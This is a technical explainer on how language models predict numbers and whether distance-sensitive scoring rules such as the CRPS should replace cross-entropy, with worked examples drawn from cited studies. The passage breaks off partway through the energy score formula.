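# Should language models be trained and rewarded with distance-sensitive scores for numeric predictions?

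## How a language model predicts a number and how the prediction is scored

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. When the text calls for a quantity, such as a price or a waiting time, the model can write a single number, but this doesn't show how far off the number might be. A fuller answer is a predictive distribution, which is the probabilities the model gives to all the values the quantity might take. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) argue in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* that distributions give users more information than best estimates do and lead to better-informed decisions.

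Forecasters made probabilistic predictions long before language models did. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives examples from meteorology, the Bank of England's inflation report and financial risk management. In *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict a heart-safety measurement for candidate drugs and the running time of programs for graphics chips. For running time, a user may want to know the chance that a program overruns its time budget. Models can also stand in for human experts in estimating cost, risk or prevalence, but their uncertainty estimates there have so far been poor. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate health, personality and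 labour-market statistics, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time. One suspected cause of poor numeric uncertainty estimates is the usual training loss, which gives no credit for a near miss.

### From digits to a distribution over numbers

Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models, Google's PaLM and the early versions of Meta's Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open GPT models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that two of Anthropic's Claude models also group digits in threes from the left, so 12345 would become 123 followed by 45.

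Take a model with one token per digit, and ask it how many milliseconds a program will run. Suppose it gives probability 0.6 to a first digit of 4. After that 4 it gives 0.5 to another 4, and after 44 it gives 0.2 to a 9. The probability of the numeral 449 is the product of the three:

P(449) = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06

The same multiplication gives a probability for every number from 000 to 999. These probabilities add up to one if the model can choose only digits and has to stop after three. Yan and colleagues impose both conditions and pad short numbers with leading zeros. In ordinary use, some probability goes to a fourth digit, a decimal point or a word like "roughly". Even then, a model that writes numbers token by token implicitly defines a distribution over the numbers it can write, as *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) points out.

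The ten numbers from 440 to 449 all begin with 44, so their combined probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, however the model divides it among the last digits. Early digits place the number roughly and later ones refine it. But 449 and 450, which are one millisecond apart, differ in the second digit, so their probabilities are calculated from different second-digit and last-digit probabilities. The model has to learn from data to give neighbouring numbers similar probabilities, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

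### Cross-entropy and rewards

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, summed over tokens. If the program took 449 milliseconds, the losses for the three digits above are 0.51, 0.69 and 1.61 (in natural logarithms), or 2.81 in total. Logarithms turn products into sums, so this total is also minus the logarithm of 0.06, the probability of the whole number. Statisticians call that quantity the log score, so cross-entropy on the digits already scores the whole number, even though it is computed one digit at a time. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) state the same equivalence for any token sequence in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*.

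Developers first apply this loss to very large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they apply it again to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as program listings with their measured running times. The correct text exists in advance, and training raises the probability of its tokens.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The model samples a complete answer, called a rollout, and a program converts it into a single number, the reward. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, observe that this suits goals that are easy to evaluate but hard to write down as correct text. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for one question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose three rollouts give 430, 452 and 700, and the reward is minus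 the distance from 449. The rewards are −19, −3 and −251, with an average of −91. The differences from that average are +72 for 430, +88 for 452 and −160 for 700, so training pushes the model towards the two closer answers.

A reward can easily include the distance between the predicted and true numbers, because it can be any quantity that a program can compute from an answer. A supervised loss has to be a formula in the model's probabilities, so choosing one takes more care.

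### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a predictive distribution against the value that occurred. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) treats the score as a loss, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reverses the sign and treats it as a reward, but the two conventions are equivalent. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other distribution gives a worse one.

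It is easy to invent a sensible-looking score that fails this test. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and the score is a penalty equal to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. An honest report of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A report of 1 receives no penalty if it rains and a penalty of 1 if it stays dry, so the forecaster can lower the expected penalty to 0.30 by exaggerating. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) note in *Properization* that the best report under this score is always 0 or 1, whatever the forecaster believes. The expected penalties for four possible reports when the true chance of rain is 70% are as follows.

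| Reported chance of rain | Absolute gap | Squared gap | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier score, which squares the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, is strictly proper, and so is the log score. This means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. A score is proper but not strictly proper if other reports can tie with the honest one but never beat it. For example, suppose she believes an outcome has a probability of 0.70, and she loses one point whenever the outcome she called more likely fails to happen. She expects to lose 0.30 whether she reports 0.51 or 0.99, so she gains nothing by lying or by being precise.

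The definition also applies to a model in training, because training moves the model's probabilities towards the values that minimise the average score. Under an improper score, those values differ from the frequencies in the data, and more data will not remove the difference.

### Local scores and distance-sensitive scores

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred. The statistician José Bernardo proved in 1979 that it is essentially the only proper score with this property when there are more than two possible values. Shao and colleagues think this is why it is so widely used in language modelling. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and every other proper score for whole texts requires probabilities for texts that did not occur. Numbers have far fewer possibilities, since three digits allow only a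 thousand values.

Because the log score is local, it ignores how far the wrong values a model considers likely are from the value that occurred. If two models both give 449 a probability of 0.06 and 449 occurs, both get a log score of 2.81, even if one spreads the remaining 0.94 between 440 and 460 and the other puts it all above 900. A distance-sensitive score would rate the first model better, because it improves when probability on wrong values moves closer to the value that occurred. The best-known example is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the prediction with the outcome at every threshold on the number line. By Bernardo's result, any proper score that counts distance must be non-local. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a score should count distance. Bernardo held that only the probability close to the true value should matter in judging a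 scientist's conclusions, while Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists took the opposite view.

A distance-sensitive score is not necessarily proper. One example is the average squared distance between the outcome and a value drawn from the predictive distribution. If 440 and 460 are the only possible outcomes and equally likely, the true distribution scores 200 on average. The report "450 for certain" gets a better (lower) score of 100, although 450 never happens. Gneiting and Raftery show that, in general, a forecaster does best under this score by reporting the mean with no uncertainty.

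### Calibration and sharpness

A proper score combines calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a test of language models on estimation problems, explains that when a model is calibrated, events to which it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time, and its 90% ranges contain the true value in 90% of cases. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distribution is, and it can be measured without knowing any outcomes.

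A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre that changed from one outcome to the next. An ideal forecaster knew each centre and predicted exactly that distribution. A second forecaster ignored the centre and predicted the long-run distribution every time, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. Both passed the standard calibration check, although the first forecaster's predictions were more useful. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose making forecasts as sharp, or narrow, as possible while keeping them calibrated. Strictly proper scores respond to both calibration and sharpness, which makes them convenient for training, but you can't tell from an improved score which of the two has changed.

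### Digits, whole numbers and words

A distance-sensitive score could apply to the loss on each digit, the model's distribution over complete numbers, or the uncertainty it states in words, with different results. Discussions of language models and numbers tend to conflate these three.

Critics of cross-entropy often start with how it scores a single digit. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) objects that the loss treats digits as unrelated classes, so when the correct digit is 9, it gives no more credit for probability on 8 than for probability on 1. This describes the loss correctly, but the distance between digits is an unreliable guide to the distance between numbers. For example, the last digits of 449 and 450 are nine apart, although the numbers differ by only one.

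Multiplying the digit probabilities gives the distribution over complete numbers. An outsider can estimate this distribution by asking the same question many times and measuring the spread of the answers, which is the model's sampled uncertainty. This takes a lot of computation, as *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) points out, because each number takes several steps to generate. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, its digit probabilities depend on the reasoning it produced in that run, and only the spread across many runs shows how much its conclusion varies.

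Stated uncertainty is a range, a set of quantiles or a distribution that the model writes in its answer, such as "between 400 and 520 milliseconds, with 90% confidence". The digits of 400 and 520 are also tokens with their own probabilities. Training with cross-entropy on a text that contains this range teaches the model to reproduce it, but doesn't compare the range with the 449 milliseconds that the program took. To make that comparison, someone has to extract the range from the answer and apply a scoring rule to it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the training of stated confidence as applying a proper scoring rule to a value expressed in language. Most such work has dealt with right-or-wrong answers. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting, argues that the usual confidence measures do not carry over to continuous quantities and judges models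 by their prediction intervals.

A model's sampled answers can differ greatly from the distribution it describes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. On five tasks with a prescribed distribution over a few options, they measured error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Repeated single answers had an average error of 0.52, compared with 0.03 when the model described the whole distribution in one reply. In OLMo-2, a model family with a fully public training history, the sampling error grew with every stage of training after the first, from 0.24 to 0.44. Arabi and colleagues found a similar gap in a small Qwen model. Told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability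 of 0.678 when asked to produce a flip.

In these experiments, the model samples from a distribution it is given. This is easier and more artificial than forecasting an unknown quantity, so the gap between the model's stated probabilities and its samples may be a different size in forecasts. The experiments do show that a model can state good probabilities while its own answers follow quite different ones. Training that corrects the sampled numbers may not change the stated ranges, and vice versa. A developer who wants better numeric uncertainty therefore has to decide which of these, if any, to grade by distance: the individual digits, the distribution over complete numbers, or the ranges and distributions that the model states.

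## Whether cross-entropy distorts a model's uncertainty about quantities

Cross-entropy is commonly criticized for treating 4 as no better than 7 when the correct digit is 3. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, call this a misalignment between token-level objectives and continuous values, and think it has held back the use of language models for numerical prediction. Xingyou Song and Dara Bahri of Google DeepMind defend the loss in *Decoding-based Regression*. The criticism is accurate about a single training example but mostly wrong about what a model learns from many, although it identifies a weakness when data are limited.

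### What the digit losses add up to

Cross-entropy ignores the distance between numbers, but a model can still learn from the data which values are likely. Suppose a quantity is 3 in 60% of cases, 4 in 30% and 7 in 10%. One model predicts exactly these probabilities, and another swaps the last two, putting 10% on 4 and 30% on 7. When the answer is 3, both models get a loss of 0.51, so the first gets no credit for putting more probability on 4, which is closer to 3 than 7 is. But the answer is 4 three times as often as it is 7, so over many examples the first model's loss averages 0.90 and the second's 1.12. If a quantity tends to fall near 3, most of the training labels are near 3, and a model that puts its probability there gets a lower average loss.

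The same argument works for longer numbers, because the digit losses add up to the log score of the complete number, which is strictly proper. If *p* is the true distribution and *q* is the model's, the model's expected loss exceeds the best possible one by

Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over all numbers *y*. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree on every number. In the example it is 0.22, the gap between 0.90 and 1.12. Yan and colleagues prove a similar identity for labels that are rounded or give only an upper or lower bound. There, the excess loss is the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of the reports.

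Writing numbers as digits doesn't restrict the distribution either. Any distribution over three-digit numbers can be written as first-digit probabilities, second-digit probabilities for each first digit, and last-digit probabilities for each pair. With enough data and a flexible enough model, predicting the true distribution, including any skew or second peak, therefore gives the lowest cross-entropy. A distance-sensitive score can't improve on that optimum, since a strictly proper score has the same optimum and an improper score may have a worse one.

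### Errors that cost the same

Real models have limited data and capacity, so they stop short of the optimum, and it matters which errors remain. Suppose a program takes between 495 and 504 milliseconds, with all ten values equally likely. The first digit is 4 or 5, with probability 0.5 each. The second digit must be 9 after a 4 and 0 after a 5. The last digit is then one of five equally likely values.

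A model might learn which second digits occur but not how they depend on the first. It would then give 9 and 0 a probability of 0.5 each, whether the number began with 4 or 5, so a quarter of its probability would go to numbers beginning with 40 and another quarter to numbers beginning with 59. If it had learned how the last digit depends on the second, half of its probability would be on 400 to 404 and 595 to 599, at least 91 milliseconds from any time the program can take.

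The correct distribution gives each possible time a probability of 0.1, for a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats (units of natural logarithm). The faulty model gives each one 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, for a loss of ln 20 = 3.00 nats, which is ln 2 = 0.69 nats higher. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 490 to 509 also gives each possible time 0.05, so its loss is also 3.00 nats.

| Predictive distribution | Cross-entropy | Standard deviation (ms) |
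|---|---|---|
| Even over 495 to 504 (correct) | 2.30 | 2.9 |
| Even over 490 to 509 | 3.00 | 5.8 |
| Second digit ignores the first | 3.00 | 69 |

The slightly wide forecast would serve almost any purpose. A 90% range from the faulty model would run from 400 to 598, which is useless for deciding whether the program fits a budget of 520 milliseconds. With more data, cross-entropy would correct either error, since both models are 0.69 nats above the minimum. The sound part of the complaint is that if a model can correct only one error, cross-entropy rewards either correction equally, while a distance-sensitive score would favour removing the numbers near 400 and 600.

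Cross-entropy penalizes a model even less for putting a little probability on numbers of the wrong magnitude. Moving 1% of a model's probability from numbers around 500 to numbers around 5,000 adds only about 0.01 nats to its loss, but raises its mean prediction by 45. Song and Bahri observed such outliers in trained models, and found that averaging more sampled answers could make the average worse, because each extra sample could be an extreme value. They reduced the problem by training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit, although too many repetitions made the task harder to learn.

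### Carries and spellings

The program's running time is hard to predict because its range includes 500, and every digit changes between 499 and 500. Likewise, with leading zeros, 0999 and 1000 share no digit in any position. A training example with the answer 0998 raises the probability of the prefix 099, and so of 0999. It doesn't raise the probability of 1000 in the same way, and it makes 1 less likely as the first digit by making 0 more likely. A network can still learn that 0999 and 1000 are close, since the same parameters produce all of its digit probabilities, but it needs examples from both sides of the boundary to do so.

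*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that language models' representations of integers blend numerical distance with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another. By edit distance, 499 is closer to 599 than to 500. Stating in the prompt that the integer was a number rather than a string reduced the blending but did not remove it. Errors like those of the faulty model above are therefore plausible in practice.

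One value can also have several spellings, such as 50, 50.0 and "fifty". Suppose a model is certain of the value and gives these spellings probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its loss is 0.36 if the text contains 50 and 2.30 if it contains "fifty", although it was right about the quantity both times. The log score is still proper for the text, and adding up the probabilities of the spellings still gives the right probability for the value. But counting only one spelling can give the wrong probability. Suppose 47 and 50 are equally likely, and writers always put 47 in digits but write 50 as a word 40% of the time. A perfect model would give "47" a probability of 0.5, "50" 0.3 and "fifty" 0.2. Anyone who looked only at digits would conclude that 47 had a probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

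A fixed format avoids this problem. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) uses special tokens for the sign, the exponent and each digit, so that 72.5 becomes 725 × 10⁻¹, and allows the model to generate only valid numbers. General-purpose models have no such format and are poor at relating one notation to another. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50% to 70% correctly (guessing would give 50%), but they made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

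The networks nevertheless contained this information. Yuchi and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the models' hidden states, the internal values that a network computes at each token, and these classifiers identified the larger number in 94% to 99% of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the classifier's loss raised it to 95%. Since cross-entropy on suitable examples removed most of the errors, a shortage of such examples is a more likely cause of those errors than the loss itself. The extra gain suggests that a loss that includes information about magnitude can help when examples are limited. However, these comparison questions did not test the models' uncertainty.

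### Digit decoders as density estimators

*Decoding-based Regression* separates the effect of writing numbers as digits from everything else a language model does. Song and Bahri attached a small decoder to an ordinary neural network and trained the decoder with plain cross-entropy to write numbers digit by digit.

Their theory considers numbers between 0 and 1 in binary. The first bit gives the half in which the number lies, and each further bit halves the interval again. After *k* bits there are 2ᵏ equal intervals, and the decoder's probabilities form a histogram over them. Suppose that the decoder can represent any such histogram and that training finds the best fit to *N* examples. The expected squared error between the true density *f* and the histogram, integrated from 0 to 1, is then

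(2⁻²ᵏ / 12) ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2ᵏ / N + smaller terms

The integral term is the error from approximating a curve by flat steps, and each extra bit divides it by four. The other term, 2ᵏ / N, is noise from having few examples in each interval, and each extra bit doubles it. For a bell curve and 16,384 examples, the best choice is about 5 bits, or 32 intervals. With 10 bits, the noise would be 32 times as large as with 5. In decimal notation, each extra digit multiplies the noise by ten.

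This formula applies to a model that learns nothing about a value from its neighbours, which is what critics of cross-entropy fear. With 1,024 examples and more than 9 bits, the trained decoders' error was well below the formula's prediction. A conventional histogram output, with a separate probability for every interval, followed the formula closely. Song and Bahri suggest that the decoder and its training procedure favour smooth distributions. If so, the network supplies some of the smoothness that the loss doesn't require, and the digit format helps, because numbers with the same early digits share the probabilities of those digits.

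They also compared the digit decoder with other outputs on real datasets, using the average log score on new examples, where lower is better. A mixture network, which predicts a weighted sum of bell curves, was sometimes the best. On Airfoil it scored 0.12, against 0.34 for the decoder. But it did much worse than the decoder on Bike (4.59 against 0.10) and Kin40K (7.49 against 0.12). The decoder stayed below 0.7 on every dataset and beat the histogram output on all of them. For single-number predictions, the decoder ranked outcomes at least as well as a standard regression output on most real tasks with up to 10,000 training examples.

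These results show that cross-entropy on digits can produce good numeric distributions from moderate amounts of data. They don't show that it produces the best ones, because the test measure was also the log score, which ignores distance, and none of the competing outputs used a distance-sensitive loss. Yan and colleagues compared cross-entropy with a distance-sensitive loss, using a pretrained language model and 8,000 exact labels. Cross-entropy came out slightly ahead even when the test measure was the CRPS (0.2165 against 0.2197). The result could differ for a chat model, because Song and Bahri's decoders wrote only numbers and had no reinforcement learning.

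### The distributions inside language models

General-purpose language models form coherent distributions over complete numbers, at least in some settings. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Julianna Piskorz and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B thousands of artificial time series and sampled its prediction of the next number 100 times for each. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the quantiles of these samples from the model's hidden states before it wrote any digits. The probes' 90% ranges held about 91% of the samples, and their 50% ranges held 48% to 53%. Other probes identified the order of magnitude of the typical answer more than 90% of the time.

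The hidden states therefore contained the approximate size and spread of the answer before the first digit appeared. This makes it less likely that the model chooses each digit without regard to the whole number. The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar data. On real series from collections outside their training data, their 90% ranges contained 82% of the samples. The figure was 68% for probes trained only on artificial series.

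A good probe shows that the model has a definite distribution, but the distribution could still be wrong. In the experiment, the average of Llama-2-7B's samples had a mean squared error of 0.056 against the true next value, compared with 0.072 for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same series. The model achieved this without any loss designed for numbers. However, this comparison tests only the centre of the distribution, not its spread.

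Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested more directly whether cross-entropy can teach a distribution's shape. They asked models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, and compared two training methods. Hard-target training draws a number from the distribution and applies ordinary cross-entropy to its tokens. Soft-target training gives the model the exact probabilities for every next token. For the running time above, a hard target might be 497, while the soft targets would assign a probability of 0.5 each to a first digit of 4 or 5, then 1 to a 9 after the 4, and so on. Both methods have the same optimum.

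Baldelli and colleagues measured the distance between the model's samples and the target distribution. They sorted 1,000 sampled numbers, matched each to the corresponding quantile of the target, and averaged the gaps. They then divided by the width of the target's central 90%, so 0.25 means the samples were off by a quarter of that width on average. The results below are for 12 families of distributions that did not appear in training, after about 2,000 training steps with either method.

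| Model | Before training | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 | 0.172 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.129 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.247 | 0.147 | 0.156 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.099 | 0.112 |

Training with plain cross-entropy on sampled numbers reduced a distance-based error by a third to four-fifths on distributions that the models had not trained on. The differences between the two methods were within the statistical uncertainty. These results are good evidence that cross-entropy can teach a model the shape of a numeric distribution when the training data contain that shape.

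However, hard-target training used 32 draws from each distribution, while a real forecasting question usually has one outcome. Soft-target training came equally close to the target token probabilities in about a tenth of the steps, but it needs the true distribution, which a forecaster doesn't have. The prompts also stated the distribution, so the models had to reproduce a known uncertainty, not judge how uncertain they should be. Training with either method also reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems from 62% to 3%, though Qwen3-14B's accuracy did not fall. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that practice in giving short answers without reasoning caused the drop.

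### Sampling settings and later training

A model can have a good distribution and still produce misleading samples, because most software alters the probabilities before it draws a token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while lower values favour the likelier tokens and higher values make the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling keeps only the likeliest tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and discards the rest. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. For the model that correctly gave 3, 4 and 7 probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, this temperature changes them to 73%, 23% and 4%. Since 3 and 4 now make up more than 95%, top-p sampling removes 7, so it would never appear in the samples despite its original 10% probability.

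Song and Bahri accordingly found that a neutral temperature of about 1 reproduced the true distributions best. But no temperature can correct a distribution that peaks in the wrong place, because changing the temperature never changes which token is more likely. Baldelli and colleagues tried seven temperatures on their untrained models. For Qwen3-14B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the error only from 0.246 to 0.209, and at 3 no model produced valid numbers more than 30% of the time. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, ten of the twelve models did worse than they did after either kind of training.

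Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, appears to distort uncertainty more. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, without any reasoning beforehand, and measured the probabilities of the first token. The pretrained version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%. The post-trained version gave 66% to one digit and 31% to another. OLMo-3, an open model from a different developer, gave no digit more than 14% before post-training and gave the digit 3 69% afterward. The growing sampling error in OLMo-2 after its first stage of training, described earlier, fits this pattern.

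If pretraining with cross-entropy were the main cause of narrow distributions, the pretrained models should have had them too. Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause, since rewarding the accuracy of a single answer encourages a model to repeat its best guess. But post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which also uses cross-entropy, and comparing models before and after post-training can't separate the two effects. A proper score such as cross-entropy teaches a model the frequencies in its data. If people who write example answers choose 7 or 42 whenever someone asks for a random number, a model that learns from them perfectly will do the same.

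Before changing any loss, a developer can sample numeric answers to the same questions from the assistant and its pretrained version, at a temperature of 1 without truncation. If the pretrained version's answers have a reasonable spread and the assistant's don't, the problem arose in post-training, and a new loss for the digits in pretraining would not fix it.

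## How the distance-sensitive scores are computed

Most distance-sensitive scores for numbers grade cumulative probabilities, the probabilities that a quantity is at or below given values. If a program takes 449 milliseconds, the cumulative probability should be 1 at every threshold from 449 up. A model that moves probability from 450 to 900 lowers its cumulative probability at every threshold from 450 to 899, so its error grows with the distance moved.

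### Ordered categories

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score in 1969 for categories with a natural order, such as no rain, light rain, moderate rain and heavy rain. At each boundary between categories, it squares the gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and the correct value, which is 1 if the outcome fell below that boundary and 0 if it fell above. The score is the sum of these squares. The quadratic score extends the Brier score to several categories by squaring the error in each category. Here are two forecasts for a day with light rain, along with their quadratic scores.

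| None | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Quadratic score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The forecast that favours moderate rain has cumulative probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the correct values are 0, 1 and 1. Its score is 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.38. For the forecast that favours heavy rain, the last cumulative probability is 0.5, which adds 0.25 instead of 0.01. Both forecasts have the same quadratic score. They also have the same log score, because both give light rain a probability of 0.3.

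### A yes-or-no question at every threshold

James Matheson and Robert Winkler extended this idea to continuous quantities in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973). They objected that the continuous versions of the log score and similar rules ignore how much probability lies near the value that occurs. They proposed choosing a threshold *t* and treating "is the quantity at or below *t*?" as a yes-or-no forecast, which an ordinary rule such as the Brier score can grade. A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold in advance does best by stating honest cumulative probabilities at every value. Matheson and Winkler then added up the scores over all thresholds so that the result wouldn't depend on an arbitrary one. While finishing the paper, they learned that a researcher named Brown had found an apparently equivalent rule by another route. Statisticians usually cite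 the journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), as the origin of the CRPS.

If *F*(*t*) is the predicted probability that the quantity is at or below *t*, and *y* is the observed value, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

where 1{y ≤ t} equals 1 if *y* is at or below *t* and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, the integral becomes a sum over whole-number thresholds.

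For example, suppose a quantity turns out to be 50. Forecasts A and B both put a probability of 0.10 on 50, so both have a log score of 2.30. Forecast A puts 0.45 each on 49 and 51, and forecast B puts 0.45 each on 10 and 90. Forecast A gives a probability of 0.45 that the quantity is at most 49, which is false, and 0.55 that it is at most 50, which is true. It is therefore off by 0.45 at both thresholds and has no error at any other, so its CRPS is 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. Forecast B is off by 0.45 at all 80 thresholds from 10 to 89, so its CRPS is 80 × 0.45² = 16.2.

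Matheson and Winkler noted that an experimenter could weight the thresholds to make people pay more attention to the values that matter most. They also considered other yes-or-no scores, but the sum of the log score over all thresholds may not be finite.

Yan and colleagues show how to compute cumulative probabilities from the digit probabilities that a language model outputs. A three-digit number is at most 449 if its first digit is below 4, if it starts with 4 and its second digit is below 4, or if it starts with 44. Suppose the model gives these cases probabilities of 0.10, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The cumulative probability at 449 is then their sum, 0.58, which we get without adding up the probabilities of 450 separate numerals.

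### The same score from distances

The CRPS can also be written without thresholds. If *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the predictive distribution, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E stands for the average over draws. The score is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. For forecast A, these averages are 0.90 and 0.99, and 0.90 − 0.495 = 0.405, as before.

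To see why the two formulas agree, note that the distance between two numbers is the total length of the thresholds that separate them. Consider a threshold *t* at which the forecast's cumulative probability is *p*, and suppose the outcome is at or below *t*. A draw lands on the other side from the outcome with probability 1 − p. Two draws land on opposite sides from each other with probability 2p(1 − p), and half of that is p(1 − p). The threshold therefore contributes

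(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)²

which is its Brier score. If the outcome is above *t*, the contribution is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is again the Brier score. Adding up over all thresholds gives the integral.

If a forecast is a single number, its draws never differ, so the CRPS is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. The CRPS therefore has the same unit as the quantity being predicted and, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, can be used to compare single-number forecasts with full distributions. Forecast B scored 16.2, which is worse than the 10 that a single guess of 60 would have scored. Forecast A did better than a single guess of 49 or 51, which would have scored 1.

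The distance formula also made the score easier to use. Early users of the CRPS had few exact formulas and often had to approximate the integral numerically. Gneiting and Raftery derive the result for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. A forecast of 450 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 30 scores 7.0 if the program takes 450 and 43.6 if it takes 510. When there is no such formula, a program can estimate both averages from sampled numbers.

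### Why honesty gives the best CRPS

Suppose the true probability of being at or below a threshold is *g*, and a forecaster reports *f*. Her expected Brier score at that threshold is

g(1 − f)² + (1 − g)f² = (f − g)² + g(1 − g)

If *G* is the true cumulative distribution, adding up over all thresholds gives

expected CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt + ∫ G(t)(1 − G(t)) dt

The second integral measures how spread out the true distribution is, and the forecaster can't change it. The first integral is the excess over the best possible score. It is never negative and is zero only if the two cumulative distributions are the same, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Matheson and Winkler described the two parts as rewarding honesty and sharpness.

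Without the term for the distance between draws, the score would be improper, like the average squared distance discussed earlier. If forecast A is the true distribution, the expected score would be 0.99 for reporting A honestly and 0.90 for reporting "50 for certain". Subtracting half the average distance between draws lowers the honest report's expected score to 0.495 and leaves the other at 0.90.

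The two faulty models of running time from the previous section had the same cross-entropy, but they differ in excess CRPS. The best possible expected CRPS in that example is 1.65 milliseconds. The slightly wide forecast exceeds it by 0.43 milliseconds, and the one with half its probability near 400 and 600 exceeds it by 11.68 milliseconds, about 27 times as much.

### Several quantities at once

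Scoring each quantity separately ignores how they vary together. Suppose two programs share a machine, and each takes 40 or 60 milliseconds with equal probability. One forecast is that they will take the same time, and another is that they will take different times. If both programs take 40 milliseconds, each forecast has a CRPS of 5 for each program, so the CRPS can't show which forecast was right about how the times vary together.

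Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score for such cases. It replaces the distance between two numbers by the straight-line distance between two points:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β

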